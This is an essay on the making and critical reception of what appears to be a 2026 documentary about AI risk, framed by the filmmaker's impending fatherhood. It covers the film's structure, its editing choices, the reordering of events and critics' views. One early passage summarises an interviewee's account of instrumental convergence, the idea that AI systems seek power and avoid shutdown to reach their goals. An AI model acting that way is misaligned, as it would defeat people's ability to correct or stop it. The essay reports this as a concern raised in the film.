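Tyrell still accepted the idea for the film. In the interview that StationLM transcribed, he says he can't contribute to a documentary unless something in his own life relates to the subject. He had the usual concerns about AI, and fatherhood made him care more. He told POV Magazine that he went through all of Roher's panics too and was glad to have them "off camera". He also told TheWrap that a lot of people would detach from ninety minutes of talking heads, and that the family scenes work as emotional "lily pads" between the difficult parts.

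Roher was less happy about being at the centre of the film. "I didn't love it," he says in *I Have This Baby on the Way. Are We Doomed?* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a *Time* article from the day of the release.

### The journey on screen

The finished film opens with a love story. Before the title appears, Roher meets Caroline Lindy, says within ten minutes that he is going to marry her, then discovers AI and panics. The cutting is choppy and full of flash frames. Broadway says the editors talked about cutting the film as if it had ADHD, like Roher. Lindy narrates, and Film Festival Today's *SXSW Review* (2026) describes her contribution as both sceptical and hopeful.

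Roher then asks his experts to define AI as simply as they can, which Screen Anarchy says is much harder than it sounds. One speaker says that a language model picks up patterns in text, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence, and that AI can likewise uncover the patterns of the whole universe. Muldowney and Bender cite this as an example of the nonsense Roher lets his guests say unchallenged.

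The people who expect catastrophe come first. Thezvi, who reviewed the film, says they make their case in terms an ordinary person can follow. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, explains instrumental convergence. Whatever goal a system has, it has a reason to seek power and avoid being switched off, because both help it reach that goal. It could harm people without hating them, as road builders destroy an ants' nest that is in the way. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, argues that making things smarter than ourselves is plainly unsafe and that nobody needs a more elaborate argument. When Roher asks his guests whether they would have a child now, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the danger, says he wouldn't.

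Roher is terrified. Lindy tells him she needs him to find some hope, so he looks for optimists. Peter Diamandis, founder of the XPRIZE competitions, tells him that technology has improved human life throughout history. Guillaume Verdon, founder of the AI start-up Extropic, promises that it will continue to do so. The optimists describe a personal tutor for every student, an AI doctor in every home and an end to poverty and disease. One mentions asteroids and argues that the real question is whether humanity can survive without artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people in all areas. They also tell Roher that there has never been a better time to have a child, and he cheers up.

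The optimists' case is thinner than the worried experts' case before it. Thezvi says it amounts to the claim that technology was good before and so will be good again. Screen Daily (2026), which admires the film much less, calls it a facile sales pitch. Ostrovsky finds the difference in standing between the two groups disconcerting. The worried include an inventor of ChatGPT and one of the scientists known as the godfathers of AI, while the optimists include the founder of LinkedIn and a physicist who became famous on Twitter.

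The next part brings the two sides together. The editors called it "The Promise versus the Peril", and Broadway thinks an earlier name was "The Dual Use Problem". Reality TV World's *Sundance movie review* gives the main example, that an AI able to cure cancer could also make bioweapons. Emily M. Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others also raise existing harms in this part, including deepfakes, inequality and the use of water and electricity. Jason Matheny, who heads the research organisation RAND, supplies the word "apocaloptimist" on screen, according to Film Festival Today.

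Coombe says the editors then had to explain why the answer was "a little of both", and they used the AI race to do it. Leahy says the worst possible situation is several projects racing towards general intelligence at once. Tristan Harris describes a narrow path between two bad choices: releasing everything without restraint, which invites disastrous misuse, and stopping altogether, which gives up the benefits and would work only if every country, including China, agreed.

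Roher breaks down on the phone to his parents about halfway through the film, according to Screen Daily, or about two thirds of the way through, according to Tyrell's interviewer. When they ask what his film is about, he tells them it is "about the end of the world". Tyrell says the scene is there because Roher's anxiety needed an outlet. Otherwise, the audience would just take on that anxiety and feel lousy.

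Roher then climbs his mountain of junk to the chief executives, hoping for answers. Sam Altman tells him OpenAI makes AI safe by testing it and releasing it in stages, and can use its lead over competitors to do so. Dario Amodei wants governments to help with coordination and safety, and Demis Hassabis says any coordination would have to be international. On children, Amodei advises people to do whatever they would have done anyway. Ted Tremper told Ostrovsky that this section is deliberately unsatisfying, to show that the people at the top have no plan either.

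The film seems about to end on a hopeful series of shots of babies, but Roher then asks viewers to contact their representatives and press for an international treaty. Roher recalled to Toronto Life that Lindy says in voice-over, "The world's always ending, but the world's always beginning too." The *Art of the Cut* interviewer recalled that the last frame shows Roher carrying a child of about two.

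### Finding the order

The editors kept the film's main sections on cards. The frightening interviews always came near the beginning and the optimists later. Almost everything around those sections moved, especially the opening.

Broadway wanted to start with jokes because the interviews were so dark. Judging by her description, the best of her about 22 openings cut between the story of how Roher and Lindy met and Zoom interviews with ordinary expectant couples, who bickered and remembered things differently. It had nothing to do with AI. When Lindy came into the office and watched it, she laughed and said, "Oh! It's a comedy!" Broadway told her it wouldn't stay one.

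That version revealed the pregnancy at the start. Paul Rogers, the additional editor, had the idea of holding it back, and Coombe made the change permanent. He thought the news was "a bomb that needed to drop later", after the audience had met Roher, so that it would set the story in motion. The expectant couples then had to be cut, because their scenes made no sense without the pregnancy.

Roher supplied the replacement. He kept asking the others whether they had seen the short film he made for his wedding, about how he and Lindy fell in love, and a version of it became the opening. The editors had meanwhile dropped the scene of him trying an image generator, which had gone stale. But he still mentions the experience in the interview with Altman. Muldowney and Bender report that he says the project began when he was playing with an image generator, "probably yours", and felt both terrified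 and impressed. This account leaves out the producers who had recruited him, as does his line about starting the film because of the pregnancy.

The couple's private conversations fill the section between the pessimists and the optimists. Coombe says that section developed as the editors discovered more and more "secret recordings that Daniel had been making with his wife". He doesn't say whether Lindy knew about them, but she probably didn't object to the result, since she narrates it. The recordings make her important to the plot, because on screen she is the reason Roher stops listening to the pessimists and goes to find somebody more cheerful.

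The abandoned animated film about two futures had a complete screenplay. Broadway looked forward to shocking viewers who thought they were watching a documentary by dropping them into a grand piece of fiction. In the finished film, the pessimists and the optimists describe the two futures instead, and Roher's changing moods connect them.

The chief executives appear last in the film partly by luck. Coombe thinks the early plan may have been to scatter them throughout, like the other interviewees. By the time they agreed, getting them felt like a coup, and the editors realised that viewers would have nothing to wait for if they had already been hearing from them. Coombe calls holding them back a way of "putting some plot into this otherwise academic essay". Tremper says the disappointment when the film reaches them is deliberate. That is probably true of the edit, but the team can't have planned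 it from the start.

### Roher's face

Broadway kept a separate bin for Roher's reactions and asked the crew to film him more often. "He's us," she says. She would put his expression next to an expert's words to show viewers that somebody like them had heard it too. Coombe says the cuts to Roher are usually there to get a laugh or show how he is feeling.

Coombe admits that many of those reactions come from other moments in the same interview. Broadway defends them as "still real, even if they're fake", which is true in the sense that Roher did make those faces. But the film's story is largely about how each person's words affected him, and a reaction taken from another moment is weak evidence of that.

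Roher tells Harris that he has a baby on the way and asks whether we are doomed. "It's not good news," Harris replies. The editors then cut to the camera on Roher's laptop, which was facing him, and the audience sees him head-on for the first time, from where Harris is sitting. They use that camera only once. Broadway says the shot also slows the film down enough for the answer to sink in.

Coombe says the moment is powerful because Roher is talking to the person who has been most honest with him throughout the project. But Broadway remembers the laptop being there for "the first interview", and the crew filmed Harris on the first weekend. If the footage is from that weekend, Roher asked his most desperate question almost as soon as filming began.

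### A journey in a different order

Other parts of the story happened in a different order from the one on screen. Roher knew his wife was pregnant before he filmed anyone. The film reveals the pregnancy later, which has confused at least one reviewer, at The Joy of Movies, who writes that Roher's wife became pregnant during the production. Roher probably called his parents within weeks of the first shoot, though on screen the call looks like the result of a long ordeal. His son was probably about a year old by the time Roher met Altman.

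Muldowney and Bender noticed something similar from the footage alone. Roher presents the third group of interviews as a new set of people who will help him get past the two extremes, but many of the clips come from interviews the audience has already seen. Muldowney and Bender conclude that the footage contradicts the story. Some of those clips could come from return visits, since the team went back to many of its main interviewees. Still, Harris warns of disaster in one part, grants that the benefits are real in another and describes the narrow path in a third, and he may well have said all three on the same day.

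Documentary makers constantly rearrange time, and nothing here suggests that Roher invented his fear. The call to his parents is good evidence that he didn't, because he recorded it before anyone had decided to use it. Thezvi says the film works only because it is "centrally real", and he seems to be right about the emotions. The rearrangement matters more for the second half of the title, *How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which leads viewers to expect an account of what changed Roher's mind. The order of the film suggests that he heard one side, then the other, and then worked out the truth. He actually seems to have been hearing much of it at once, and months after the release he told Democracy Now! that he was still really scared.

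### Whether the family story helps

Reviewers who like the personal frame say it makes an abstract subject easier to grasp. Ostrovsky thinks the film is most powerful when it connects Roher's feelings to his interviews, and compares it to the way *Navalny* showed the Russian state through one man and his family. Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, writes as a father of three and calls Roher's heartfelt curiosity a strong approach. Latina Media Co's *"The AI Doc" Wants Hope in the Age of Machines* credits fatherhood with giving the film its emotional weight. The documentary site Nonfics finds most first-person films about issues self-serving but makes an exception for this one because Roher asks what anybody would ask. The site concedes that people already interested in AI will learn little.

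Tyrell wanted to reach people who would rather not think about AI, and professional critics' reviews can't show whether he did. The small box office suggests that few of these people bought a ticket, though a drier film might have drawn even fewer.

TheWrap's review objects that Roher's emotional voice-over and the constant cuts to his face make a story that affects everybody seem to be all about him. Nonfics says the same cuts make him easy to identify with. Tyrell was aware that the film could seem self-centered. He admires Sarah Polley's *Stories We Tell*, a documentary about her own family, as the first personal film he had seen that didn't feel overly self-indulgent.

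Roher is harder to identify with if you don't share his feelings about children. In a review on her own site, Sarah G. Vincent (2026) thinks the film is less about AI than about parenthood. She dislikes the message she sees in it, that family is wonderful and you should have a baby, and points out that many women are wary of having one because they would have to do the work. Thezvi sees the same message and wishes more films had it. Roher probably wouldn't dispute that the film has this message, since he told TheWrap that having a child is the most "life-affirming, joyful, optimistic action one can take".

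A more serious complaint is that the frame substitutes Roher's feelings for scrutiny. Screen Daily says that personalising the story gets in the way of rigorous investigation, and finds his relief unconvincing when the optimists cheer him up. Vincent accepts that this is a participatory documentary, in which the filmmaker's involvement is meant to shape the result. But she objects that Altman's manner comforts Roher even though an earlier montage gives him reasons for suspicion, and that the film uses a universal feeling about babies to deflect criticism.

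Tremper answers that the film offers a range of views so that viewers can "go on their own adventure". Tyrell adds that the team felt pressure to get things right, because people who could dismiss the film would dismiss the subject too. But leaving the judgement to viewers works only if they can assess the views they hear. Thezvi says a careful observer will notice that the optimists hardly make an argument. The team made the film for newcomers, who are the least likely to notice this and can take their cue from Roher's visible relief.

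Critics also disagree about whether the film says enough about the harm AI is already doing. Silverstein says it doesn't dismiss this harm, and lists suicides linked to ChatGPT, deepfake abuse and the environmental damage from data centres. Tallerico thinks these subjects get too little time, and wanted Roher to ask who would be able to afford digital tutors and doctors. Ostrovsky says the film gives little attention to people who think AI is overhyped. Thezvi is content with the balance because he thinks extinction matters more and some of the other worries are overblown.

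The baby may partly explain why the film gives more attention to the future than to present harms. Asking whether to have a child now makes a person think about the next twenty years more than about strangers who appear in deepfakes today. But the baby can't be the whole explanation. Few things would frighten an expectant father more than a chatbot encouraging a teenager to commit suicide, and the film includes parents who went through that. The editors could have given them more time without leaving Roher's story. Tyrell says the hardest part was choosing what to leave out, and repeats Roher's comparison with a film about transportation, which could cover aeroplanes, engines or seat upholstery.

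TheWrap and Screen Daily both find it strange that two filmmakers barely mention what AI might do to filmmakers. The team had at least considered the subject, since Coombe says one of the questions the editors asked about Roher as a character was whether AI might take his job. They could have built the film around that fear, but many more people are parents than film directors.
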